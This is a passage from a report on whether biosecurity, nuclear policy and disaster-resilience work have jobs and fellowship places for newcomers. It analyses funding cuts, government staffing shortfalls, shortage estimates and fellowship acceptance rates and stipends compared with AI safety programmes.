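The institute's research centre, the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, will stay open, with offices in Monterey, Washington, Vermont and Vienna. Middlebury says Soka University of America plans to continue the degree in nonproliferation and terrorism studies. If that plan fails, fewer new graduates will compete for nuclear jobs in a few years. For now, the institute's closure mainly adds experienced teachers and researchers to the competition.

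Government has lost expertise too. The Arms Control Association's *The Vanishing Infrastructure of Arms Control* (2026) argues that the losses include trained people, working routines and the professional relationships that a government needs to negotiate. This may be the best argument that nuclear policy lacks people, but it doesn't show that anyone is hiring them. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, has expired, and Longview says that no successor is under negotiation. Without talks, a foreign ministry has little reason to hire negotiators. This looks like what Barnow and colleagues call a social demand shortage, a need that no employer is hiring to meet.

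That could change quickly. In December 2026 the Arms Control Association's magazine reported that China, Russia and the United States were to discuss reducing nuclear risks. If serious negotiations followed, governments would want people who had negotiated or verified a treaty before, and they can't train such people in a few months. A student who learns verification now may be very useful then. But the talks may not happen, and the student needs another way to earn a living in the meantime.

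### Whether nuclear policy has vacancies for juniors

Nuclear organisations hire beginners, usually as research assistants or interns. There seems to be no public count of these posts across the field, or of how many people apply for each. A few months of listings from the main think tanks, with the number of suitable applicants for each job, would be much better evidence than funding totals of whether the field is short of staff.

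The funding evidence makes it unlikely that many junior jobs are unfilled. Funders describe good projects that lack money, and grantees say they worry about keeping their current staff. Neither MacArthur's evaluation nor the consortium's announcements mention paid junior posts that stayed empty because nobody suitable applied. On this evidence, nuclear policy outside government is limited by funding. Some useful work has no paid post, and employers can probably fill the junior jobs that do exist.

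A junior who gets one of those jobs will therefore usually displace a runner-up. The runner-up could be very good, since the field has shed experienced staff, although someone with twenty years' experience may not want to be a research assistant. As with a fixed number of fellowship places, an entrant only slightly better than the runner-up would add little.

People who bring their own funding, such as doctoral students with university stipends, can work on verification without taking money from a think tank's budget. They still need supervisors, but they don't displace anyone the think tank would otherwise have paid.

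### Resilience work that has a price but no post

The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) studies how people could eat if harvests or industry failed around the world. *ALLFED emergency appeal* describes it as the only organisation devoted exclusively to preventing a collapse of the global food system in such disasters. Denkenberger, who co-founded ALLFED, wrote the appeal with two colleagues in 2025 after the group lost much of its expected funding.

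The Survival and Flourishing Fund had provided most of ALLFED's money for years. At the end of 2024, ALLFED learned that it would receive far less than it expected because the fund was shifting towards AI safety. ALLFED tried to raise $800,000 during 2025 and warned that it would otherwise have to halve its budget and cut its team in June. Several teams at Coefficient Giving, which had never given ALLFED a grant, considered the appeal and decided that ALLFED did not fit their programmes.

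By November 2025, ALLFED had halved its programmes and its team. It needed about $400,000 on top of what it expected from major funders to keep its core staff and most important projects going for another year. Neither funding appeal gives the number of staff, but ALLFED puts the cost of one full-time researcher with support at about $80,000, so $400,000 would cover roughly five researchers.

An organisation that has just cut half its team is clearly short of money, since it had found suitable people but could not keep paying them. If a donor restored the budget, the obvious candidates would be former staff who had not found other work, so a new graduate would have to compete with people who had already done the job.

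ALLFED has published an unusually clear list of work it would do with more money:

| Work | Cost | What the money would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Plans to protect vital services in an extreme pandemic | $80,000 | About one full-time researcher, with support |
| Research on surviving nuclear war combined with industrial collapse | $80,000 | About one full-time researcher, with support |
| Preparing Australia's food system | $90,000–130,000 | Policy work |
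| Protecting critical infrastructure in the European Union | $60,000–80,000 | Policy work |
| Growing crops in a chamber that imitates nuclear winter | $100,000 | Chamber rental, staff and writing up, over a year |
| Growing crops outdoors in similar conditions | $200,000–600,000 | One or two staff, plus $125,000–450,000 of materials |
| A student project on ventilation in a pandemic | $30,000 | Sponsorship, materials and advice |

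Each row describes useful work that has no funded position, if ALLFED is right about its value. The first two come closest to jobs, because $80,000 would pay a researcher for a year. The outdoor crop trial costs far more but might employ only one person, since most of the money goes on materials. Even the student project in the last row needs funding, because someone has to advise the student and buy the equipment. An applicant who offers to work without pay may therefore still be asking for money ALLFED doesn't have.

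ALLFED asks for volunteers, including board members. Someone with accounting experience could help a small charity straight away, but a volunteer who needed weekly supervision would take time from a team half its former size.

The cuts are not yet visible in ALLFED's research output. JuanGarcia, Denkenberger and colleagues (2025), in *ALLFED's 2025 Highlights*, count sixteen papers released that year, and Denkenberger writes in his appeal that ALLFED submitted sixteen in 2024. These figures are poor evidence that ALLFED managed well with fewer people, because papers can take a year or more to appear and many of those from 2025 probably contain work by staff who have since left. The cuts may not affect the number of papers until 2026 or 2027.

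### Why a lack of money is not proof of neglected value

A field can also lack funding because funders considered the work and preferred something else. MacArthur stopped funding nuclear policy after concluding that its grants would not achieve their main goals, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund stopped funding most resilience work because it considered AI more urgent. Someone who agrees with those judgements has reason not to treat every unfunded project as an opportunity.

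ALLFED's appeal links to several outside assessments, whose conclusions differ widely. The research group CEARCH estimated that campaigning for government food plans could be about 30 times as cost-effective as a typical charity recommended by GiveWell, which looks for the most cost-effective ways to help people in poor countries. Vasco Grilo guessed that work to prevent famine after a nuclear war was roughly as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities. Nuño Sempere strongly disagreed with ALLFED's own estimates, but thought the case for having an organisation working on this was relatively solid. The assessments leave a great deal of doubt about how much good one more researcher would do, though none suggests that the work is worthless.

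Denkenberger argues that resilience receives so little money that the next dollar does about as much good there as in AI safety, not that the two should receive equal funding. This is again the argument from diminishing returns, and it supports donating more strongly than applying for a job. A donor can add to ALLFED's budget straight away, but that budget has to grow before ALLFED can hire an applicant.

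Governments could be in a different position from ALLFED, which is only one organisation. ALLFED has advised officials in Britain and Argentina, so some governments take an interest in these disasters. But there seems to be no public count of the officials who plan for a year of failed harvests, or of vacant posts for such officials. The closest thing to an opening in the biosecurity newsletters was the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's pool of contractors, which would suit few new graduates.

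Universities may offer a beginner a better way in. The consortium's $491,000 grant to Wisconsin–Madison pays for a model of the consequences of nuclear war that other researchers will be able to use, and Longview also considers proposals on resilience and the effects of nuclear weapons. A graduate student in climate science or agriculture could study the same questions with university funding and keep skills that other employers want. Someone with a well-paid job might do more by giving ALLFED $80,000 than by joining it, because the money could bring back a researcher who already knows the work.

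## National workforce shortages and why they measure something else

Official shortage figures are far larger than anything in biosecurity or nuclear policy. The American Association of Colleges of Nursing, for example, cites a federal projection that the United States will be short 267,330 full-time registered nurses by 2028. Most of those nurses would spend their careers treating ordinary illnesses. The country would certainly need nurses in a severe pandemic, but it would want these ones even if no pandemic ever came. Someone could nevertheless quote the projection, or a shortage of public health staff, biosafety officers, reactor engineers or weapons-laboratory staff, as evidence that catastrophic-risk work lacks people.

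The nursing figure is also a forecast, not a count of jobs. The federal agency HRSA (2025) projects the supply of nurses and the demand for them, and defines the percentage shortage as 1 minus the ratio of supply to demand. A state with 90 nurses and a demand for 100 is therefore 10 percent short, even if no hospital there is hiring.

### How researchers arrived at 80,000 missing public health workers

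The Public Health Accreditation Board's *Protecting the Public's Health* (2021) gives a widely cited estimate that American state and local health departments need at least 80,000 more full-time staff, an increase of 80 percent. A peer-reviewed version, *Staffing Up and Sustaining the Public Health Workforce* by Leider, McCullough and colleagues, gives the same number.

The researchers used figures from 168 local health departments in Colorado, Ohio, Oregon and Washington, three of those states' health departments, and national surveys. They used these to model how many staff health departments nationwide had and how many they would need to provide a minimum package of public health services. They estimated a shortfall of 54,000 people in local departments and 26,000 in state ones. Departments reported much of the data themselves and did not always agree on what the package included, and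 Oregon's figures were for 2015.

The estimate also leaves out surge capacity, the extra staff that departments would need in an emergency, so it omits many of the people a severe pandemic would require. Much of the staff it counts would never work on such a pandemic.

It also doesn't show that departments had 80,000 jobs to offer. The project was meant to help them win funding. Brian Castrucci, whose de Beaumont Foundation helped run it, said that "who fills that gap, and with what money" remained open questions (Route Fifty, 2021). This is a social demand shortage, like the one in arms control.

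An older survey shows how far need and vacancies can differ. For the 2017 *Assessment of Epidemiology Capacity in State Health Departments*, state epidemiologists reported how many epidemiologists they had, how many more they needed, and how many posts were vacant:

| Full-time posts, 2017 | All epidemiology | Infectious disease | Emergency preparedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filled | 3,369 | 1,838 | 118 |
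| More needed | 1,199 | 338 | 36 |
| Vacant | 353 | 159 | 9.5 |
| Being recruited for | 314 | 141 | 10.5 |

Only 29 percent of the posts that states needed were existing vacancies. In preparedness (earlier called bioterrorism in the survey), the headline need of 1,199 corresponded to about ten jobs across all participating states. These numbers are too old to show what is open now.

### Staffing in the American nuclear complex

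The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) maintains American nuclear weapons and works to prevent their spread. Its small federal staff oversees about 70,000 contractors. In *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2024), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, describes two studies that found this staff too small. In 2018, NNSA and the federal personnel office compared workloads with staffing and concluded that NNSA needed 1,928 full-time posts, 320 more than it had. In 2020, NNSA also considered future projects and put the best staffing level at 2,369 posts by fiscal year 2026. GAO judged the methods of both studies sound.

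NNSA grew towards that level at first but has since shrunk. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* report of October 2026 found that its federal staff had fallen from a peak of 1,991 early in fiscal 2025 to 1,755 by the second quarter of fiscal 2026. That is 614 below the level in the 2020 study. The Department of Energy has asked Congress to fund only 1,992 posts in fiscal 2027, which would cover about 237 of the missing staff and leave about 377 unfunded. These differences are approximate because some of the numbers count people and others count full-time equivalents.

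Many of the funded posts would do little to directly prevent a nuclear catastrophe. The Department of Energy requested $32.8 billion for NNSA, including $27.4 billion for weapons activities and $2.4 billion for preventing proliferation. People disagree about whether the weapons work reduces risk, since some believe that modern weapons deter attack and others fear an arms race.

### What the job cuts of 2025 did

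Government policy created much of the recent gap. According to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, more than 150,000 federal employees accepted an offer to resign in return for several months' paid leave. NNSA also fired about 300 people in February 2025 and then rushed to rehire many of them (Flatoff, 2025, *NNSA Workers Fired, Rehired*).

National security posts were exempt from that year's federal hiring freeze. Even so, NNSA hired only 35 people over four quarters while 256 left, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The National Security Exemption Was Good for Thirty-Five Hires* (2026), a blog post about GAO's findings. NNSA's budget for salaries and expenses rose from $500 million to $525 million between fiscal 2025 and 2026, so a smaller budget does not explain the fall in staff. GAO says NNSA limited hiring and stopped workforce planning in response to presidential directives.

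The same thing happened elsewhere. At the Energy Department office that cleans up nuclear waste, 312 of the 409 people who left in fiscal 2025 took buyouts, according to E&E News' *Congressional watchdog raises alarm over staff shortage at DOE nuclear waste cleanup*. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had about 30 percent fewer employees in 2026 than in spring 2025, according to a union-backed analysis described in CBS News' *CDC staffing drops 30% as layoffs, retirements and resignations reshape agency*. In October, ABC News' *CDC lags in hiring behind other health agencies after DOGE cuts* (2026) reported that the CDC was still slow to replace the staff it had lost. Some CDC programmes, including ones on Alzheimer's disease, drowning and rape prevention, have money from Congress but too few staff to function, according to the Associated Press' *CDC Has Zombie Programs*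 (2026).

Cuts like these can produce a shortage and unemployment at the same time. Suppose an agency that needs 100 specialists has 90, then loses 20 and stops hiring. Its shortage triples from 10 to 30, but it has no vacancies, and up to 20 experienced people are looking for work. A graduate who chose the field because of the shortage would find no openings at the agency and more competition for jobs elsewhere.

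How much more competition juniors face depends on who left. Of the 112 NNSA employees who took the resignation offer, 84 retired, and most of them probably don't want another job. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, lost a net total of about 500 staff between July 2024 and June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirement, according to GAO's *Nuclear Power*. If these agencies start hiring normally again, juniors could find more openings than usual, though fewer people would be left to train them.

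Health departments may soon add to the number of people looking for work. COVID-19 money paid for an average of 33 percent of states' epidemiology staff in 2021, and that year's *Assessment of Epidemiology Capacity in State Health Departments* warned that the money could not support those staff beyond 2026. Baltimore's health department gets about 38 percent of its budget from federal sources. Its commissioner, Michelle Taylor, says in Trust for America's Health's *Underfunded and Under Strain* (2026) that departments normally had six months to a year to prepare for a cut, which gave them time to train staff for other work.

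### From 10,000 vacancies to ten jobs

Suppose a country has 10,000 vacancies in public health, all of them funded. The occupation is broad, and includes nurses, restaurant inspectors and people who run services for the elderly. The shares in this table are invented for illustration:

| Vacancies | Illustrative share of the row above | Number left |
|---|---|---|
| All public health | – | 10,000 |
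| Work that involves pandemics | 10% | 1,000 |
| Work mainly on worst-case pandemics | 5% | 50 |
| Open to a junior without a licence or security clearance | 20% | 10 |

Ten jobs is 0.1 percent of the original 10,000. Doubling all three shares would give 80 jobs, still less than 1 percent. If the 10,000 were an estimate of need rather than a count of vacancies, and only 29 percent of the posts existed, as in the 2017 epidemiology survey, the original shares would leave about three jobs.

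The real shares vary by occupation. Infectious disease accounted for 45 percent of epidemiology vacancies in 2017, so 10 percent would be much too low for epidemiologists. It may be closer for a whole health department. Baltimore's health department has a budget of about $200 million, and services for older adults were allocated $91.5 million in fiscal 2026.

The third row changes the count the most. Someone who thinks all work on pandemics helps prevent the worst ones would leave that row out and count 200 junior jobs instead of 10.

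### Ordinary health departments and the worst outbreaks

There is a good case for leaving that row out. A pathogen that could kill a large share of humanity might first appear as a few odd cases in an ordinary hospital, and a local epidemiologist might investigate them. *Public Health Workforce Gaps, Impacts, and Improvement Strategies from COVID-19* reports that local health departments took on most of the responsibility for testing, contact tracing and vaccination during the pandemic. The 2021 epidemiology assessment also warned that losing staff makes departments less able to detect and investigate threats.

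Another 80,000 public health workers could reduce catastrophic risk substantially, even if each contributed very little. As a guess, suppose an ordinary public health worker does 1/200 as much as a specialist to prevent the worst pandemics. Then 80,000 of them would do as much as 400 specialists, about 2.5 times the roughly 160 people Bakerlee counted in the field.

That matters to a government deciding how much to spend on public health, but much less to a person choosing a career mainly to prevent catastrophes. That person can fill only one of the posts and would contribute 1/200 as much as a specialist. They might still prefer the ordinary job because it does good every year, whether or not a pandemic comes, or because they can get it.

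A few jobs in the nuclear complex are more directly connected to catastrophe. Newhouse (2026) reported in *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions* that NNSA has reduced this oversight. At one field office, the number of staff who do this work fell by about 40 percent. Replacing them would help keep weapons-usable material away from thieves, but the agency's total shortage doesn't show how many such jobs there are.

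### Checking a shortage figure

The size of a staff shortage depends on the staffing level it is measured against. GAO put the nuclear clean-up office's vacancy rate at 45 percent, because the office had 856 staff at the end of fiscal 2025 and had said in 2023 that it needed 1,515. The office now proposes a level of 950, according to the American Nuclear Society's *GAO: Staffing problems continue to plague DOE-EM* (2026). Measured against 950, the gap is only about 10 percent. But officials were not planning to reduce the office's responsibilities, and they intended to hire 174 people in fiscal 2026, Government Executive (2026) reported. If nobody left, that would bring the staff to 1,030, more than the office now proposes.

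Shortage estimates also depend on who supplies the numbers and what they count. When NNSA asked the contractors at its sites what extra scientific and technical staff they would need, the answers came to $1.2 billion a year for 20 years. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026) found that NNSA's own officials considered the data unreliable. The laboratories differed on which costs to count as staff and which as equipment and other programme needs.

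Applicants can't do much about a shortage if the employer can't hire or isn't trying to. Since July 2024 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has had special powers to hire people directly and to pay them more. Two years later it had used neither, although it had given 18 employees $335,000 in bonuses under the same law. Officials said they first had to finish assessing which staff they needed.

National totals do not show differences between places, which can be large. HRSA projects that in 2038 Alaska will have 21 percent of the licensed practical nurses it needs, while Oklahoma will have 139 percent. A nurse in Oklahoma who trained because of a national shortage might have to move far to benefit from it.

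The kind of work the missing staff would do also matters. The nuclear clean-up office was short hundreds of people, and GAO's report identified 59 vacant positions as a high concern because they were key to safety, according to The Spokesman-Review. Those posts may also require long experience. At Hanford, a former plutonium production site in Washington state, qualifying to direct certain large projects can take up to ten years, and officials may still regard someone who has worked there for two to five years as a new hire, according to Weapons Complex Monitor.

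Security clearance can delay people who have already been chosen, and more applicants would not fill their posts any sooner. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* that the federal cybersecurity agency had roughly 250 prospective hires waiting for clearance in September.

An agency can be short of staff even when there is no official figure for the shortage. Newhouse (2026) reports in *FEMA slashed staff without considering the effects on future disaster response* that the Federal Emergency Management Agency, which coordinates the American response to disasters, cut its workforce without considering the effect on future disasters and has no strategic plan for working out how many people it needs. It could be badly short of people who plan for extreme disasters, but without such a plan nobody can say how many more it needs.

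## Early-career fellowships in biosecurity and nuclear policy

The best-known early-career fellowship in biosecurity rejects about nine in ten applicants, as does a newer one in nuclear policy. Fellowships in AI safety also turn most applicants away. But people can keep their jobs while they take part in the biosecurity or nuclear policy fellowship, so an applicant rejected from either may already be doing the kind of work that a rejected MATS applicant is still trying to start.

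Fellowships in biosecurity and nuclear policy either introduce professionals to one another, offer a supervised research project, or place someone in a government office or think tank. A beginner needs a project or a placement more than a network, but there is little public data on how many people apply for either.

### Networks for people who already have jobs

The Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity fellowship (ELBI) lasts a year and consists mainly of three workshops, each several days long, where fellows meet senior people in the field. For the 2024 class, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security chose 30 people from about 350 applicants, its largest pool up to then. It chose 31 from more than 300 for 2025 and, according to *Center for Health Security announces fellows accepted to Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity* (2025), 25 from more than 270 for 2026. The acceptance rate was about 8.6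 percent for 2024, at most about 10 percent for 2025, and at most about 9 percent for 2026.

Few of these fellows are beginners. At least ten of the 25 in the 2026 class worked for governments or international bodies, including the US State Department, the UK Cabinet Office and the World Health Organization. According to the centre's *Apply to the ELBI Fellowship*, applicants need a master's degree or doctorate, a place on a doctoral programme, or at least three years' relevant work. One member of the 2026 class, Maximilian Görlitz, was also a mentor for Pivotal's new biodefence fellowship that year.

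ELBI can therefore make people in biosecurity better at their jobs without adding anyone to the field. SecureBio had someone in each of the three classes. The contacts these fellows made may help SecureBio, but don't fill its vacancies. Rejection also does less harm than it does at a full-time fellowship, because a runner-up with a job misses a year of workshops but keeps working.

The number of applicants to ELBI has fallen by up to 23 percent in two years, while applications to GovAI's fellowships nearly doubled in one year. ELBI never had many applicants, though, and the centre gives no reason for the fall.

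Nuclear policy has a similar programme, the Nuclear Futures Fellowship. Ploughshares' *2026 Nuclear Futures Fellows Application Guidelines* (2026) describes a programme running from June 2026 to July 2027, with video coaching, four days of in-person teaching and a final project. Fellows study ways to imagine and plan for different futures, and apply what they learn in their existing jobs. Past projects listed in Ploughshares' *Nuclear Futures Fellows* include a paper on American strategy towards Iran. The first two cohorts drew more than 250 applicants for 20 places, according to *Reimagining security for a more humane and resilient future*, a page from Horizon 2045, whose methods the fellowship teaches. At most 8 percent of applicants were therefore accepted.

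### The UN fellowship with 2,400 applications

The Youth for Biosecurity Fellowship, a United Nations programme for young scientists from the global South, has the lowest acceptance rate in biosecurity. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, received more than 2,400 applications from over 100 countries for the 2025 fellowship and chose 20 people. That acceptance rate, about 0.8 percent, is nearly as low as those of the AI policy fellowships at IAPS and GovAI.

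The 2,400 people who applied for the fellowship were not necessarily looking for jobs in biosecurity. In *Apply for the 2025 Youth for Biosecurity Fellowship*, UNODA asked for a "minimal time commitment". Fellows attended an online session of two or three hours about once a week for a month, prepared a group project, and spent five days in Geneva during talks on the treaty that bans biological weapons. UNODA paid for the trip. A hospital microbiologist with no plans to change career could sensibly apply.

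Applicants had to be under 35 and citizens of a low- or middle-income country that had joined the treaty, so most would also struggle to take the jobs that biosecurity organisations advertise. SecureBio's engineers, for example, have to work near Boston. Some applicants may be excellent candidates for biosafety jobs in their own countries, but the size of the pool doesn't show how many such jobs exist.

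The number of applications can also change abruptly. EEAS (2026), the European Union's diplomatic service, reports that the 2026 round drew just over 900 applications for 21 places, so the acceptance rate nearly tripled to 2.3 percent. In 2025, UNODA asked for a strong command of English. In 2026, applicants had to send a certificate, according to Opportunities for Africans, a website that lists scholarships and fellowships. The deadline was also a month earlier. Either change could have deterred applicants, but the number of young scientists able to do biosecurity work can't have fallen by 60 percent in a year, as applications did.

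Two smaller programmes serve much the same group. UNODA held a special edition for ten women in December 2025 (*Young Women Active in Biosecurity Participate in Fellowship Programme*, 2025). The International Centre for Genetic Engineering and Biotechnology offers up to 20 scientists from developing countries practical training in its laboratories in Italy, India, South Africa and China, according to the InterAcademy Partnership's *Fellowship for Scientists in the Peaceful Use of Biology and Biosecurity*. This training covers detecting and responding to biological threats, so it prepares participants for a job more directly than a week in Geneva does.

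### Mentored research

The biosecurity programmes that most resemble MATS are nearly all new. Pivotal planned its first Frontier Biodefense Fellowship for August to October 2026 in London. It offers each fellow weekly meetings with a mentor and with a research manager, and expects most fellows to produce a paper or policy brief (Pivotal, 2026). Strong projects can get up to two more months of funding. Applicants don't need a background in biology, and the programme is open to undergraduates as well as experienced engineers.

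Pivotal listed 17 mentors, about as many as a cohort of 20 would need at MATS's ratio. It also offered $1,000 to anyone who recommended a person it accepted. The reward suggests it wasn't sure of finding enough good applicants by itself, although a programme in its first year may just need the publicity.

MATS added a biosecurity track to its ten-week autumn 2026 programme and is offering it again in a twelve-week programme that starts in January 2027. In one stream, fellows work out how to stockpile masks and improvise shelters, and the mentors want people who will phone companies and build prototypes. In another, fellows analyse chat logs and laboratory notebooks from an Active Site study of how much AI helps novices with biology. A third stream, at Fourth Eon Biosecurity, develops ways to detect dangerous DNA orders by what a sequence does, including new threats that don't resemble known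 ones.

Some of this work has to stay private. According to MATS, fellows at Fourth Eon sign an agreement that covers confidentiality and allows a review before they publish. This is sensible, but it could leave a junior fellow with less to show an employer than someone who spent the same ten weeks on a published AI safety paper. A mentor's reference would then matter even more than it does in AI safety.

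ERA, which also runs AI safety fellowships, launched an eight-week AIxBio fellowship with the Cambridge Biosecurity Hub. ERA recommends it for doctoral students and professionals from neighbouring fields, among others. According to EBRC's *Internship at Cambridge Biosecurity Hub* (2026), the summer 2026 round lasted ten weeks, and the organisers said they might help fellows with exceptional opportunities pay for a career change. The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI), in Massachusetts, has also been setting up an AIxBio fellowship. It advertised for a founding organiser in *Program Lead, AIxBio* and for part-time research managers in *Research Manager, AIxBio (Part-time)*, so some of the new jobs are in running the programmes.

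SPAR takes less of a fellow's time. It says projects typically need 5 to 20 hours a week for three months. Its spring 2026 round was the first to include biosecurity, but most of the more than 130 projects were on AI. SPAR's published acceptance rates are from autumn 2025, before it added biosecurity.

These programmes could soon produce more trained people than biosecurity can employ. If Pivotal, ERA, CBAI, MATS and SPAR each took 20 biosecurity fellows in one round, the minimum Pivotal planned, they would train 100 people in a field where Bakerlee counted about 160. Many would go back to a doctorate or to AI research, but if a third looked for biosecurity jobs, they would fill all 30 junior posts imagined earlier for Bakerlee's ten projects. Fellows from a second round would then need new projects, or more junior posts on the existing ones.

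In nuclear policy, mentored research is available mostly to undergraduates and to people with doctorates. The James Martin Center took 11 undergraduates in the summer of 2025, according to its *Summer 2025 Program Fellows*. They attended lectures, joined the centre's research and did their own projects. The centre will stay open after the Middlebury institute that houses it closes, but the summer programme might not continue.

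The Stanton fellowships fund a year of research on nuclear security at several institutions. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, awards up to two a year. For 2026–27 they were open only to American citizens at postdoctoral level, according to its *Stanton Nuclear Security Fellowship*. Its list of past fellows has none for 2021–22, one for each of the next two years and two for 2024–25. RAND's *Stanton Fellows* lists one for 2026–27. Texas A&M University had two in 2025–26, according to NSSPI's *Texas A&M Stanton Nuclear Security Fellows Participate in 2025 Fellows Meeting*. A new graduate would have to finish a doctorate before applying for most of these places.

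The Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, has long run a part-time programme in which graduate students and young professionals write papers on nuclear questions. The programme gives them feedback on their work and contacts, but not a full-time job.

### Placements in government and think tanks

A fellowship placement can create a temporary job at an organization that has useful work but no money to hire. The Horizon Fellowship, for example, is for people who know about AI, biotechnology or other new technologies. Fellows train part-time for about three months, then Horizon helps them look for a host in a federal agency, Congress or a think tank. Horizon pays them during the placement, but the host must provide a supervisor.

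Nearly all Horizon fellows find a host, and over 90 percent of alumni have moved into full-time policy or government roles, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career*, which reprints Horizon's call for applications. These are the best job figures for any fellowship described here, but they count only people Horizon had already selected. Its standard twelve-month places typically go to people with a doctorate or at least three years' experience, many of whom might have found policy jobs anyway. People with less experience can apply for six months at a think tank, but not for a place in government. For 2027, Horizon has added a level for people with at least twelve years' experience.

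Horizon's 2025 cohort had 27 fellows, its largest up to then, according to Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* (2026). That total covers every technology, so the number working on biosecurity was smaller. Adding up places across programmes would also double-count people who joined more than one, such as a member of ELBI's 2025 class who was a Horizon biosecurity fellow at the US Defense Department.

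Brown University's Pandemic Center also places fellows in organisations that work to reduce biological threats in Africa. Its *Fellowship Announcement* lists at least five places for 2026, for applicants with a graduate degree and about five years' further training or experience.

The Scoville Fellowship is one of the few full-time routes into nuclear policy for new graduates. It also covers subjects such as climate security and pandemics. Fellows spend six to nine months at one of 25 non-profits in Washington, where they do research, writing and organising under a supervisor. They need a bachelor's degree, and the selectors prefer people without much experience in Washington. But the Scoville Fellowship's *Application Information* warns that the programme is "extremely competitive" and unsuitable for people who only want to try a semester in the city.

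Early-career fellowships in biosecurity and nuclear policy have very few places. The Scoville Fellowship's *Meet our Fellows* lists three people for spring 2025, three for autumn 2025 and two for spring 2026. MATS planned about 24 times as many places for a single summer as Scoville filled in autumn 2025 and spring 2026 combined. Funding is also a concern for the host organizations. In *2026 Finalists*, Scoville tells candidates to ask whether funding cuts could endanger the project they want to join, and says two think tanks may be unable to host anyone in autumn 2026.

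The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, also employs new graduates for a year as research assistants, some of them on nuclear policy. Universities nominate the candidates, so a count of Carnegie's applicants would leave out students who sought a nomination but didn't get one, and would understate how many people wanted a place.

The US government has its own fellowship, the NNSA Graduate Fellowship, which places people in NNSA's offices. Its 2025–26 class finished in April, according to PNNL's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) Graduate Fellowship Program* (2026). NNSA has been hiring very few federal employees, so fellows may have to look for work with its contractors, even though a year inside an agency would normally be a strong start to a career there.

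At least one placement programme has closed. The Council on Foreign Relations sent university scholars to work on nuclear security in government and international organisations for a year. The programme ran from 2011 to 2018, according to the council's *International Affairs Fellowship in Nuclear Security*. MacArthur's departure from the field does not explain the closure, because the Stanton Foundation funded the programme and it ended before MacArthur decided to leave.

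### Whether only AI safety has too many applicants

The numbers are most complete for programmes that don't lead to a job:

| Field | Programme | Places a year | Applicants | Length | Supervised research? | Leads to a job? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | ELBI, 2026 | 25 | 270+ | A year, part-time | No | Many fellows already have one |
| Biosecurity | UN Youth for Biosecurity, 2026 | 21 | 900+ | Three months, part-time | Poster project only | No placement |
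| Biosecurity | Pivotal, 2026 | At least 20 | Unknown | Nine weeks | Yes | No placement |
| AIxBio | ERA, summer 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Ten weeks | Yes | No placement; some may get money to change career |
| AI and biosecurity | MATS biosecurity track | Unknown | Unknown | Ten to twelve weeks | Yes | No placement; often a 6–12 month extension |
| AI and biosecurity | SPAR biosecurity projects | Unknown | Unknown | Three months, part-time | Yes | No placement |
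| Technology policy | Horizon, 2025 | 27 | Unknown | Six or twelve months | Supervised policy work | Over 90% of alumni enter policy or government |
| Nuclear | Nuclear Futures | About 10 | About 125 | About a year, part-time | Project with coaching | Fellows already have one |
| Nuclear and other security | Scoville | 5–6 | Unknown | Six to nine months | Supervised research and advocacy | Not guaranteed |
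| Nuclear | Stanton, at two institutions | Up to 4 | Unknown | Twelve months | Postdoctoral research | Not guaranteed |
| Nuclear | James Martin Center, summer 2025 | 11 | Unknown | A summer | Yes | Fellows are still students |
| Nuclear | NNSA Graduate Fellowship | Unknown | Unknown | About a year | Work in NNSA offices | Possible, but NNSA hires few people |

At least some programmes in biosecurity and nuclear policy have more applicants than places. ELBI and Nuclear Futures each have 10 to 13 applicants per place, compared with 17 at MATS. MATS is much closer to these programmes than to the AI policy fellowships, which have around 200. But ELBI's applicants are largely people with graduate degrees or several years of work experience, so its acceptance rate is weak evidence of how a rejected MATS applicant would do in biosecurity.

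Scoville probably rejects most of its applicants as well, because it has so few places. If 100 people applied for five places, its acceptance rate would be 5 percent, slightly lower than MATS's. That would still be far fewer applicants than the thousands who apply to AI safety programmes, and a funder could pay for all 100 to take part for less than the cost of a large AI fellowship. In nuclear policy, a low acceptance rate can result from a lack of money even when few people want to enter the field.

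For biosecurity, the most useful missing number is how many applicants Pivotal's mentors would have accepted with enough places. If they approved, say, 60 people for 20 places, biosecurity is already turning away good applicants for lack of room. If they had trouble filling the 20 places, there was room for a programmer or engineer whom MATS had narrowly rejected.

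## Pay, prestige and the pull of AI work

A programmer who joined Pivotal's biodefence fellowship after MATS turned them down would have received £6,000 to £8,000 for nine weeks. An Anthropic fellow in London gets about £20,800 for the same length of time. Pivotal also provides weekday meals and help with accommodation, but these probably cover only part of the difference.

### Stipends

In the United States, Anthropic offered its May and July 2026 fellows $3,850 a week. Over four months that comes to a little more than $65,000, according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*. Other fellowships pay much less, whatever their field:

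| Fellowship | Field | Stipend per week | What else fellows get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May and July 2026 | AI safety | $3,850 | Benefits |
| MATS, autumn 2026 | AI safety and biosecurity | About $1,150 | Housing, meals and travel |
| Council on Foreign Relations (Stanton), 2026–27 | Nuclear, after a doctorate | About $1,940 | No benefits |
| Scoville Fellowship, 2026 | Nuclear and other security | About $990 | Part of health insurance, travel to Washington |
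| Brown University Pandemic Center, 2026–27 | Biosecurity | About $580 | Possible work travel |

MATS pays only $717 a month more than Scoville in cash, but it also provides free housing in Berkeley or London, which is probably worth more than that. More than 80 percent of MATS fellows also get a 6–12 month extension at $7,680 a month, while nuclear fellows have nothing comparable. Scoville received a "final grant" from one of its funders in December 2025, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Herbert Scoville Jr. Peace Fellowship*.

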